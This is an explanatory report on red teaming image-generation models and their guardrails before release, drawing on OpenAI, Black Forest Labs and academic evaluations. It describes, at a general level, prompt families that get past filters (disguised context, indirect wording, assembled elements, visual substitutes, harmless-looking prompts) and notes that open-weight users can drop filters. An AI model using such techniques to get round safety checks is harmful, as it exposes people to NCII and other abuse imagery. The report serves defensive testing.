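# Red teaming image-generation models before release: testing the model and testing its guardrails

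## The image model and the guardrails around it

An image-generation model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description (text-to-image) or from a description and one or more uploaded pictures (image-to-image). OpenAI says its image products make 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Some users ask for pictures that the developer prohibits, so developers try to produce those pictures themselves before release, and often pay outside specialists to try as well. This structured adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or produce prohibited output, is called red teaming.

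A commercial image generator has an image model and guardrails, and any of these parts can fail. Guardrails are checks outside the model that refuse a request or block an input or output image. All the guardrails in one product make up its safety stack. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse, lists both generating harmful content and failing to block it among the things testers may look for. These are failures of different parts, and a tester who sees only that no prohibited picture appeared cannot tell whether the model or a guardrail prevented it.

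### The pictures testers look for

A violative image is one that breaks the policy testers measure the system against, so whether an image is violative can change when the policy does. OpenAI's DALL·E products had technical blocks meant to prevent any image of a public figure. When the company built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it began to allow images of adult public figures, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) (a system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards). A harmless portrait of a head of state was therefore violative under the first policy and permitted under the second.

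The two harms that matter most in this kind of testing are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here means synthetic sexual images of real people, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual imagery of minors, including synthetic images. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image models, explains how the company's human labelers applied these definitions to particular images. For potential NCII, they considered, among other factors, whether the image showed a person in a state of undress and whether that person was identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded images or general knowledge. For potential CSAM, they considered age, nudity anywhere in the frame, and other sexual, suggestive, abusive or obscene features. The law limits what testers may generate or possess when testing for CSAM, so they partly rely on proxy tests,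 which are lawful tests on a harmless or less harmful subject. They use the results to infer how a model would behave on a subject they may not test.

Besides sexual content, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists categories for hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political imagery, abuse, and violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, plus a catch-all category for things like religious figures and fabricated depictions of real people. OpenAI also tests for images that contain dangerous information, such as an infographic that would help a novice make a biological toxin.

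### One request, from text to picture

OpenAI has published the layout of its safety stack in more detail than most developers. It first did so in April 2026, in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, and published a revised version in September for Images 2.5. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for an image of that person in a different setting.

Before a request reaches the image model, the product checks its text against the policy. If the text fails the check, the product refuses the request. Images 2.0 did this with safety classifiers, which are programs trained to sort material into permitted and prohibited. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes checks run by a large language model.

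A second program, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, monitors all the text and images that go into the image tool. It is multimodal, meaning it processes both text and images, and it is trained to reason about content policies. If any input violates policy, generation stops. Images 2.5 adds a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded pictures, aimed at malicious edits, because a harmless photograph of a clothed adult and an instruction that may look harmless by itself can together ask for something prohibited. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the newest version, released on November 4, 2026, can also retain reference images so that users don't have to upload them each time. The picture being edited may therefore come from an earlier request.

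Uploads also pass through checks specific to child safety. One is hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of the file with fingerprints of known CSAM. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI says that when a match is confirmed, it rejects the upload, bans the account and reports the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports. Hash matching can only find material that has already been catalogued, so OpenAI also checks for new material with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* also describes. At the 2025 launch, another classifier sorted each upload into one of three classes: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. OpenAI did not then allow edits to photographs of children, and it tuned the classifier to put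 doubtful cases in the child class, accepting that some young-looking adults would be misclassified.

Then the model generates. At this step nothing but the model's own training stands between the request and a prohibited picture.

The monitor examines each finished image before the user sees it and blocks any that break the policy. It works from better evidence than the earlier text check, which has to predict from the words what the model will draw.

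Some review happens even later. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines reasoning models with human reviewers, who look for patterns across conversations, and it suspends some accounts where misuse continues. This kind of review targets the user and comes too late to block the first image, so a test that counts the images shown to the user doesn't measure how well it works.

Most of these guardrails are separate pieces of software, and some are available on their own. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that the company offers developers. The model accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Whoever runs the check can use the scores to choose how high a score must be before the product blocks anything. A lower threshold catches more prohibited pictures but also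 blocks more innocent ones.

### Safeguards in the weights

The other kind of safeguard is built into the model itself, in the numerical weights that training produces. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on safety controls for text-to-image models, makes the same distinction between internal defenses, which change the model's architecture or parameters, and external ones, which filter text or images independently of the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* used the distinction as early as 2023, treating improvements "at the model layer" separately from ChatGPT's refusals and the classifiers on prompts.

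Developers can intervene at two stages. The first is the training data. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic material before the main training run, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit, to remove known CSAM. A model that has seen little of such material should be worse at drawing it. Removing lawful nude images also helps because a model can combine features it learned separately. If it learned adult nudity from some lawful pictures and what children look like from others, it may be able to put the two together even if developers removed every illegal image from the data.

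*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) notes that retraining an image model on filtered data, as was done for the open model Stable Diffusion 2.1, can be expensive, leave in some harmful content and make the model worse at its ordinary work. The paper proposes a competing, external method, so its criticisms may be partly a case for that method. They are still plausible, because filters on billions of images will miss some harmful ones, and a model that has seen few unclothed bodies may draw clothed ones less well.

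The second stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further, after the main run, to suppress prohibited images even when a prompt asks for them. Black Forest Labs describes several rounds of targeted fine-tuning aimed at preventing such images, whether requested through text prompts or uploaded pictures. A model can avoid a prohibited image without appearing to refuse, so the company had its labelers record how the model did it, for instance by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. *Beyond the Safety Tax* warns that post-training can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses abilities the developer wanted to keep, and notes that the fine-tuning done for one model does not carry over to another.

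Safety training comes in rounds, so a developer ends up with many checkpoints (saved versions of one model from different points in its training), which can behave very differently. The common phrase "base model" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the pretrained parent from which later versions descend, as it does in *CSF* (2026), a paper on tracing where image models came from, and in the European Open Source AI Index, which lists a "base model" separately from the "end user model". It can also mean the released generator without something that the product adds. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 calls the ordinary instant mode "the base model" to distinguish it from a mode that reasons before it draws, and people who speak of red teaming the base model often mean the finished model with its filters off. A parent checkpoint with no safety training and a finished model with no filters can give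 opposite results on the same prompts. This report uses *model alone* to mean the trained weights run with no external filter. Where the stage of training matters, the checkpoint also needs to be named.

### Three kinds of test

With the parts laid out, the tests differ in which of them are running.

| Test | What is switched on | What testers count | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The model alone | Violative images per attempt | What will these weights produce when no filter is in the way? |
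| Guardrail | One guardrail or several, given requests or images already labeled as prohibited or permitted | Prohibited items caught, permitted items blocked | How well does this check separate the two? |
| End-to-end | The complete product | Violative images that reach the user, permitted requests that fail | What does a user of this product get? |

The main figure in a model-level test is the violative rate, the share of test attempts that yield a violative image. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million. An end-to-end test measures the violative rate of the product, which can differ widely from the model's. When OpenAI attacked Images 2.0 with prompts written to break its policy, 22.0% of the images generated in instant mode were violative, but by OpenAI's count only 0.9% would have got past the safety stack.

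Unlike a test of the model, a guardrail test measures recall and over-refusal. Recall is the share of violative images or requests that the guardrail catches. Over-refusal is refusing or blocking a request that the policy permits. A test that omits over-refusal is easy to pass, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Testers do not need to run the image generator. OpenAI evaluated its three-way classifier for uploads by comparing the classifier's labels with the correct ones on close to 4,000 pictures of adults and children, some photorealistic and some not. The result applies to pictures like those in the set, but it does not show how often users send such pictures or how often the model would have made a prohibited image from them.

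The first and third kinds of test can share a set of prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared unsafe output from two types of image generator: diffusion models, which form a picture by removing noise in steps, and multimodal large language models, which handle text and images in one system. The researchers then put an external detector of sexual and other unsuitable content behind each model, counted every flagged image as blocked, and scored the rest. Even after this filtering, the multimodal models still produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models. The researchers used only one detector, though, and a commercial safety system with checks on text, uploads and output might narrow or close the gap.

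### Where the boundary blurs

The model and its guardrails are harder to separate in current products than in a diagram. In ChatGPT, a user asks a chat model for a picture, and the chat model either calls the image tool or declines. Declining is a guardrail by position, because it stops the request before image generation begins, but there is no separate filter to switch off. The refusal comes from the chat model's own post-training, and OpenAI described image generation in the GPT-4o version as embedded natively in that same model. OpenAI therefore scored the product twice, with and without the chat model's refusals. With the refusals, the product let through fewer violative images but turned away more permitted requests.

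The thinking mode of Images 2.0 is harder to classify as model or guardrail. It reasons about a request and can search the web before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn a prohibited request into a permitted picture instead of refusing. On the same set of adversarial prompts, 6.7% of the images it generated were violative, less than a third of the rate for instant mode. Thinking mode is therefore safer for the person using it, but the lower rate doesn't show that the weights that draw the picture have lost any ability to draw prohibited ones, because they may simply have received milder instructions.

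A tester outside the company often cannot tell whether the model or a guardrail made an image safe. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two commercial generators on the same unsafe prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to alter the prompt so that a tamer picture came out, which the report calls "implicit sanitization". ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tended either to block the request or to let a highly toxic image through. A tame picture counts as safe in both a model-level and an end-to-end test, but protection that comes from rewriting prompts is lost if someone runs the same weights without that step. Testers can account for this only by recording exactly which components ran. OpenAI says its Images 2.5 results apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the model and safeguard configurations it evaluated.

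### When users can leave the filters out

When an image model is hosted, only the developer and its invited testers can use it without the safety stack. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone can use it without the stack. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which concerns language models, states that controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain people who have direct access to the weights. The same holds for image models. Stable Diffusion's image filter, for instance, is a separate model, documented in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, and a person who runs the generator at home decides whether to run the filter too.

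The same weights may be in use under several safety stacks, or under none. Black Forest Labs runs its FLUX.2 models on its own service with filters for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. It also publishes weights for some of them along with filters, and the license for its most capable open models requires filtering. NVIDIA hosts one of the smaller versions and, in *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, refers users to its own guardrail model and advises them to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. Black Forest Labs (2025) announced that the largest open version would run on consumer graphics cards, where only the owner can check which safeguards are on. An end-to-end test of one of these services is therefore not a reliable guide to the others, but results from testing the model itself apply wherever the weights are used, at least until somebody modifies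 them.

The operator of a hosted service can also tighten a filter the day after someone finds a way around it. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it cannot fully withdraw copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them, so anyone who kept the file can still exploit a weakness discovered after release. This is why the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test successive FLUX.2 checkpoints before publishing them. It is also why the violative rate of the model alone matters much more than that of any hosted service when deciding whether to publish the weights.

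## How an outside red team tests an image model before launch

The developer and the outside red team first agree on what to test. The developer then gives the testers a version of the model, and they write prompts and generate images. People or programs label the images, and the testers report what they found. If the developer acts on the results, the engagement ends with a second test of the repaired system. OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched DALL·E 2 in 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans these campaigns. Much of the paper's advice comes from work on language models, but it also applies to image models, and several of its examples concern DALL·E.

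### Agreeing what counts as a failure

The developer first decides which harms to test for. Ahmad and colleagues suggest attaching a hypothesis to each one about what could go wrong, who would be hurt and who would cause it. These hypotheses affect whom the developer recruits for the red team. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL·E 3 it put more weight on experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures represent people. According to HackerOne, the security company Snap hired to test its first text-to-image product, Snap's AI safety staff designed the test with colleagues from legal, policy, content moderation, and trust and safety.

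A developer's own staff usually set the first testing priorities, because they know the model and have seen the early results. If nobody on staff thinks of a harm, the company may not recruit anyone who would recognize it. OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by letting the outside experts add priorities.

The policy may also not cover what the testers find. Ahmad and colleagues say a key challenge after a campaign is working out which examples an existing policy covers. Where none does, the developer has to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers and developers can also disagree about what is acceptable. Until they settle the question, nobody can say whether a disputed image counts toward the violative rate.

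It is better to decide how bad the results must be to delay the launch before anyone sees them, since a developer with a release date has a reason to be lenient later. A test can also produce an illegal image by accident, even when testers keep to lawful subjects, so it helps to decide in advance what to do if that happens. The Tech Coalition advises companies to have reporting procedures in place beforehand.

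### Choosing the version to test

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Testing a model without safety training or filters shows the underlying risk and can guide the first rounds of post-training, but this model behaves quite differently from what the public will get. Once some safeguards are in place, testers can check whether the safety training works. Once the filters are added, they can attack something close to the product, although account bans and monitoring for misuse may still be missing. Only the launched product has all the safeguards, but by then the public is already using it.

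Black Forest Labs had Cinder test early, intermediate and final checkpoints of its FLUX.2 models so it could compare their behavior before, during and after fine-tuning and distillation. Distillation means training a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one. It produces new weights, so a developer can't assume that the distilled model will suppress prohibited images as the original does. In this case, though, the small distilled models did best.

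A finding from an early checkpoint may be obsolete by the time the report arrives. An early checkpoint can also look safer than it is. Ahmad and colleagues note that models without post-training generally don't show their full capabilities. An image model may fail to produce a convincing prohibited picture only because it draws everything badly.

The way testers access the model also affects what they find. OpenAI has given testers access through an API, which lets them send many prompts automatically; through the consumer product, which is closest to how people will use the model; and through special platforms that show several outputs side by side. A form with fixed tasks gives tidier data than an open chat window, but it encourages less exploration, so testers are less likely to find something unexpected.

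Early access also benefits the testers. Many of them do research or have business interests in the field, and Ahmad and colleagues list their head start over competitors as a fairness problem.

### Writing the prompts

Instructions to testers can be open-ended, when the aim is to discover new risks, or can name the harms, the kind of attacker to imitate and the form of the findings. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs lists five families of prompt:

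- A direct prompt openly asks for the prohibited image.
- A prompt disguised by context places a prohibited request in a setting that would otherwise be harmless.
- A prompt with indirect wording hides what its writer wants behind language that a model may follow but a filter may not recognize.
- An assembled prompt asks for elements that the policy permits separately but that form a prohibited picture together.
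- A prompt with visual substitutes asks for something that looks like the prohibited thing instead of naming it.

Direct prompts are the easiest to write, and they show whether the safety training had any effect. A model can pass these tests and still fail on prompts that avoid the words most closely tied to the harm. Red teamers testing DALL·E found that visual substitutes got past its defenses against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before deployment. Models that edit uploaded pictures also need to be tested against other types of attack.

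The mix of prompts can change the result for the same model. Suppose a model produces a violative image for 2% of direct prompts and 20% of disguised ones. Its overall violative rate is 11% if the test uses equal numbers of each, but 3.8% if nine in ten prompts are direct. Black Forest Labs used nearly 4,000 prompts across its evaluations but doesn't say how it divided them among the families, so its overall rates are best used to compare models tested with the same kinds of attack.

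To broaden coverage, the Tech Coalition recommends testing in several languages, over several steps of a conversation and with tactics that offenders currently use, since a fixed list of prompts may miss new threats.

### Prompts written by programs

Expert red teaming is slow and expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organizations with fewer resources may not manage it at scale. A language model can extend a small set of expert prompts by writing variations on them. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3. Its red teamers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm, so the company had GPT-4 generate more prompts based on theirs. It then used the larger set to check that the language model that receives requests before DALL·E 3 does either refused each prohibited request or rewrote it enough before passing it on.

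*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) compares several ways of doing this. It favors giving a language model both human-written seeds and guidance on attack strategies, and argues that this method performs consistently. However, guidance without human seeds had the highest success rate on the paper's nudity detector, at 51.4%. Human examples may therefore be more useful for keeping a test broad and consistent than for finding the most nudity.

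Programs can also search for weaknesses. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for prompts that seem harmless but produce unsafe images. A filter that reads only the text can easily miss such prompts. The program started with 30 safe prompts in each of 11 categories of harm and revised them over 20 rounds, using an automated judge's assessment of the images. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if OpenAI's moderation model passed it and a safety classifier flagged at least one of three resulting images. On four open models, the program beat three earlier automated methods in almost every comparison. It also beat them on the Stable Diffusion API, a commercial service where prompts had to pass built-in moderation.

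Ma and colleagues did not compare their program with expert-written prompts, so a developer can't use their results to decide whether to replace its experts. The Tech Coalition believes that people are better at finding new routes of attack and subtle failures, while programs test more broadly and give more reliable numbers. This division of labor is likely to last for a while, because a program guided by an automated judge will tend to miss any harm that the judge doesn't detect.

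### Generating the images

Image models are usually random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless picture once and a violative one the next time. The results therefore depend on how many images the red team generates per prompt. If each image has a 5% chance of being violative and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one violative image in three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The failure rate for the same model can also differ greatly depending on whether the red team counts failed images or failed prompts.

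Testers also need more attempts on a safer model, because it produces fewer failures to study. When OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts through the thinking mode of Images 2.0, it got too few policy-violating images to measure how well the filters caught them. It then ran the same prompts again until it had 6,944 images, according to its *System Card* (2026). This gave it more failures to measure but no new kinds of attack.

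Red teaming can also harm the people who do it, because they have to think like abusers and look at what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, particularly to members of marginalized groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

### Labeling, and what to do when labelers disagree

Somebody then has to decide which images are violative. With human labelers, the usual method is to give several people the same written definitions, have them judge each image separately and compare their answers. The researchers behind *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

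$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the two agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two labelers scored 0.786, which is good. If each had called half the images unsafe, that score would mean they agreed on about 89% of the 400 images and disagreed on about 43. They settled disagreements by discussion.

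Discussing disagreements is practical for 400 images, but it may hide uncertainty, since the final label is the same whether both people agreed at once or one gave way. Larger tests often take a majority vote, or require everyone to agree before an image counts as violative. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. Ma and colleagues had three trained annotators judge their program's results on a FLUX model, after the annotators had discussed sample cases to reach a shared standard. All three counted an attack as successful in 2% of cases, at least two did in 11%, and at least one did in 37%.

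The automated judges' results differed even more. On the same FLUX model, the success rate was 58.7% with Gemma, a general-purpose model from Google, as the judge, 49.6% with LLaVA Guard, a specialized safety model, and 1.2% with Google's SafeSearch. SafeSearch looks mainly for sexual content and violence and flags images sparingly, so its low figure is partly a result of its narrower scope. Gemma had also guided the program's search, which is some reason to distrust its figure. But LLaVA Guard had no part in the search, and its figure was still far above the human majority's.

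Some of the gap between the human and automated results arises because they were counted differently. The human annotators judged single pairs of prompt and image, and also judged whether the prompt looked harmless, whereas the automated count needed only one flagged image in three. Even so, Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their prompts "reliably elicit harmful visual content" is hard to reconcile with 11%. Their ranking of the methods is better supported, because the human annotators also ranked the new program first on all four models.

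Before using an automated labeler, testers should check it against people. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three labelers with human labels on its 400 images. The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, which is poor for a choice between two answers. A classifier called Unsafe Diffusion matched 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation model matched 89.2%, so the study used OpenAI's. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had its automated grader judge each image ten times and took the consensus. Repetition helps when a grader's answers vary, but a grader that misapplies the policy may make the same mistake ten times. OpenAI concedes in its card for Images 2.5 that automated labels may contain errors.

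The results also depend on which harms the labeling form asks about. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), annotators rated every image on five kinds of harm, including ones the prompt had not aimed at. Problematic violence appeared in 71.9% of the images made from self-harm prompts and 16.8% of those made from prompts for sexual content. A labeler who checked only for the harm the prompt aimed at would have missed this violence.

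*Just a strange pic* (2025) analyzes 5,372 comments from 637 annotators who had rated images for bias, sexual content and violence. The annotators often gave moral or emotional reasons that no label covered, and considered harm to other people as well as to themselves. Some disagreement between annotators therefore comes from different values, and more training in the definitions won't remove it. A developer still needs a yes or no for each image before launch, but it can use the comments to find where its policy needs work.

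Ordinary labelers don't know enough to judge some harms. They can see that a picture contains instructions for making a dangerous substance, for example, but not whether the instructions are right. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures from Images 2.0 that might help a novice make such a substance. The expert found that a limited number were accurate enough to be potentially helpful, and OpenAI set its safeguards based on that finding.

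### Reporting the findings

OpenAI asks each red teamer to record the prompt and output, the category of harm, a level of risk and the reasons for that level. The reasons are easy to leave out under time pressure, but without them the developer can't tell a marginal case from a serious one or apply the same standard in the next round. The report also needs careful handling, because a list of working attacks would help abusers.

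Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes the firm's work for Black Forest Labs. Its specialists wrote hundreds of adversarial prompts by hand for text-to-image and image-to-image generation, concentrating on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), deepfakes and child safety. They tested in short, intensive sprints before major updates and launches. Alice agreed on risk thresholds and content boundaries with the developer, and stored all the outputs to compare results between sprints. Early checkpoints, from before safety training, were susceptible to prompts for sexually explicit images, NCII and inappropriate deepfakes. Black Forest Labs used the findings to guide retraining and refine its policy.

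Case studies by testing firms are marketing, and this one invites the reader to book a demonstration. It claims that the work made the models' output safer and preserved their creative quality, but it gives no violative rate from before or after the retraining and no measure of quality. It also omits the team size, model versions, labeling method, agreed thresholds and any attacks that still worked at launch. Without these details, nobody outside the two companies can judge how much the testing achieved.

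The page's date, October 6, 2026, is a poor guide because Alice had already published nearly the same text under its former name, ActiveFence, and Grove Ventures' *ActiveFence Partners with Black Forest Labs to Strengthen Safety for FLUX* (2025) had announced the partnership the previous October. Black Forest Labs' February 2026 account of testing FLUX.2 credits Cinder and doesn't mention Alice.

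The case study is still decent evidence that the engagement happened and that the developer valued it, because Black Forest Labs' head of responsible development supplied a quotation. A firm can reasonably keep particular attacks secret and still publish a failure rate, as Alice did for its own benchmark, ViSAFE Bench. It ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image models and reported that half of all outputs were unsafe.

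### Fixing the system and testing it again

After the developer retrains the model or changes a filter, somebody has to check that the fix worked and broke nothing else. Repeating the whole engagement would be expensive, so developers try to turn the red team's work into tests they can rerun.

OpenAI had outside testers red team GPT-4o's image generation before launching it in March 2025. It first tested the model's raw capabilities internally to decide where the outsiders should concentrate. It then brought in vetted testers from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, and from its own Red Teaming Network, a pool of specialists from many fields recruited through an open call. OpenAI gave the testers priority topics and let them devise their own ways around the safeguards.

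After the manual testing, OpenAI turned thousands of the testers' adversarial conversations into automated evaluations and ran its safety stack on them. An automated grader checked the results for output that violated policy and for unnecessary refusals. OpenAI can now repeat the test whenever it changes a filter, without bringing the testers back.

A repeatable test doesn't fully reproduce what the testers did, because they adapted each message to the last answer and tried something else after a refusal. If the repaired system answers differently, the rest of a recorded conversation may no longer make sense, whereas a determined user would have changed course. Coverage is also uneven, because human testers follow what interests them or what works. OpenAI's human-curated set had 1,266 examples for violent, abusive or hateful imagery but only 25 for instructions for illicit activities, so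 a single failure in the smaller category would change its result by four percentage points.

To fill such gaps, OpenAI also generated thousands of synthetic conversations from the text of its policies, some with uploaded images. The system scored similarly overall on the human and synthetic sets, which gave OpenAI more confidence that its policies worked consistently. But in two categories, the human prompts were harder to stop. With the filters on but without the chat model's refusals, violative output got through in 8.6% of the human-curated cases for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, compared with 4.1% of the synthetic ones. For erotic content, the figures were 2.9% and 1.0%. The two sets may also differ in ways other than their source, but this is about as close as the published evidence comes to a direct comparison of human and machine prompts.

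Retesting also needs enough cases to distinguish an improvement from chance. For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts on two new models and on Images 2.0. The share of prompts that would have shown the user a policy-violating image was 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% and 1.41% for the new models. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. Neither decrease was statistically significant, so the new models may be safer by this measure, but the test doesn't establish that they are.

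A fixed set of prompts also becomes easier to pass over time, because the developer learns more about those prompts with each round of repairs while abusers move on to others. The Tech Coalition therefore recommends adding attacks that companies observe after launch. New outside testers would also help. Apart from the bioweapons expert, OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe no external red-team campaign, though the company may have run one without reporting it. The main safety figures it published for both products come from prompts it designed itself.

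## Testing the model without its filters

A model-level test measures what an image model will produce when no other safeguard can block the request. Testers switch off the text and image filters, remove any step that rewrites prompts, and send their requests straight to the model. If no prohibited picture appears, the cause is either the model's weights or chance. The model may never have learned to draw the subject, later training may have suppressed it, or the model may have misinterpreted the prompt.

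In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran 6,432 risky prompts through eight open models. The prompts covered 14 types of content, from explicit pornography and bloody scenes to company logos and political figures. The researchers generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if an automated judge flagged at least one. They told the judge which prohibited element to look for in each image, and its accuracy averaged 91.8%.

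| Model | Successful prompts, average of 14 categories | Successful prompts, explicit pornography |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4% | 20.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 97.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 76.0% |
| Janus Pro | 88.8% | 97.4% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| HiDream | 90.3% | 78.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 83.4% |

The averages are fairly close, but the figures for pornography are not. PixArt produced explicit images for about a fifth of the prompts that asked for them, yet it produced the prohibited content for 92.8% of prompts about weapons and conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that many of its pictures didn't match the explicit prompts, and inferred that its developers had built suppression into the weights. That is plausible, but a model that had seen very little pornography in training might behave the same way.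 Outsiders who have only the finished weights can't easily tell which explanation is right.

The researchers also conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier because they follow instructions better, but their prompt selection weakens the evidence for this. They kept a prompt only if it had already produced the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which helps explain why Stable Diffusion 3 came out worst. HiDream wasn't used to select prompts and still came second, which gives the conclusion some support, but the exact order of the models shouldn't be given much weight. Also, none of the 14 categories isolates NCII or CSAM.

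### Comparing checkpoints

A violative rate for the finished model doesn't show which part of its training made it safer. To find that out, testers run the same prompts on checkpoints saved before and after a training step, with the same settings and labeling rules. If $v_0$ is the violative rate before the step and $v_1$ is the rate after it, the proportional reduction is

$$1 - \frac{v_1}{v_0}$$

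Falls from 20% to 2% and from 1% to 0.1% are both 90% reductions. The reduction is the right number for judging the training step, but the developer needs $v_1$ itself to judge the risk of release.

Each step also needs its own pair of checkpoints, one from before the step and one from after. If a developer fine-tunes a model for safety and then distills it, but tests only the starting and final versions, the overall result could look good even if distillation undid part of the safety training.

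Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods of concept erasure, which means changing a model or the way it generates images so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. They applied each method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, on which explicit prompts originally succeeded 97.6% of the time. With the three methods that steer the model during generation and leave its weights unchanged, the prompts still succeeded 86% to 88% of the time. Three methods that edit the weights directly lowered the rate to between 40% and 67%. The three that fine-tune the model varied most, with rates of 46.0% for SafetyDPO, 19.0% for MACE and 3.2% for TRCE.

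Another weakness of the steering methods is that anyone running an open-weight model can leave the steering out, so in practice it protects no better than an optional filter.

Suppressing one subject doesn't suppress the others equally. Prompts about illegal activities succeeded 15.3% of the time with MACE and 40.1% with TRCE. MACE also cut the success rate for prompts about violence from 74.2% to 1.1%. But it made the model's pictures match ordinary prompts less well. The CLIP score, an automated measure of that match, fell from 30.97 to 25.08 with MACE and only to 30.48 with TRCE.

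The researchers describe a significant trade-off between protection and image quality. MACE shows this trade-off, but TRCE doesn't, at least for pornography. TRCE had the lowest attack success rate of the nine methods and did the least damage on both quality measures. Several of the researchers helped develop TRCE, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

Two methods, RECE and SafetyDPO, broke the model completely when the researchers applied them to copyrighted characters or political figures. A test that counted only images that violate policy would give a broken model a perfect score. Testers therefore also need to run harmless prompts on each checkpoint to see whether the model can still draw what it should.

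Checkpoint comparisons can also exaggerate an improvement if the developer has trained the model to resist the prompts used in the test. Even without such training, prompts that testers selected because they worked once will tend to work less often the second time, since some of the first successes were luck. Testers can avoid both problems by holding back some prompts that nobody uses to choose attacks or train the model.

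### Cinder's evaluation of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs built its testing of the FLUX.2 models around comparisons of this kind. The family has five open-weight models. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The four [klein] models have between 4 and 9 billion, and the company distilled them from the same parent model as [dev].

Cinder tried to elicit NCII and CSAM from early, intermediate and final checkpoints using text alone, text with one uploaded picture, and text with several pictures. Black Forest Labs fine-tuned the models further in response to the findings, and Cinder then tested the versions proposed for release. That last round used about 2,800 prompts for [dev], according to Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2-dev*. The company's February 2026 account of all five models gives a total of about 3,800 prompts.

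The company reports that its post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. It doesn't say whether the range covers different models, different harms or both. A 77% reduction leaves 23 violative images for every 100 the earlier checkpoint produced, more than eleven times as many as the two left by a 98% reduction.

Cinder ran the same evaluation on open-weight models from other firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than these rival models. The accompanying chart shows each model's violative rate relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Black Forest Labs doesn't publish the absolute rates.

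This makes the result hard to use for anything except ranking. If Hunyuan produced a violative image for half of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would fail on one prompt in 20. If Hunyuan failed on 2% of prompts, the same model would fail on one in 500. The chart would look the same in both cases. The difference matters a lot for a widely downloaded model, and the Hugging Face page for [dev] has shown more than 320,000 downloads in a month.

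It is also unclear whether each model received all 3,800 prompts or whether that is the total across all models. If $n$ independent attempts produce no violative images, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below roughly $3/n$. For 3,800 attempts on one model, that limit would be 0.08%. But if the 3,800 were spread evenly over a dozen models, two harms and two types of attack, each combination would have had about 80 attempts, and the limit would be nearly 4%. A tenfold difference between models would still be visible in the totals, but a claim about one harm and one type of attack would be much less certain.

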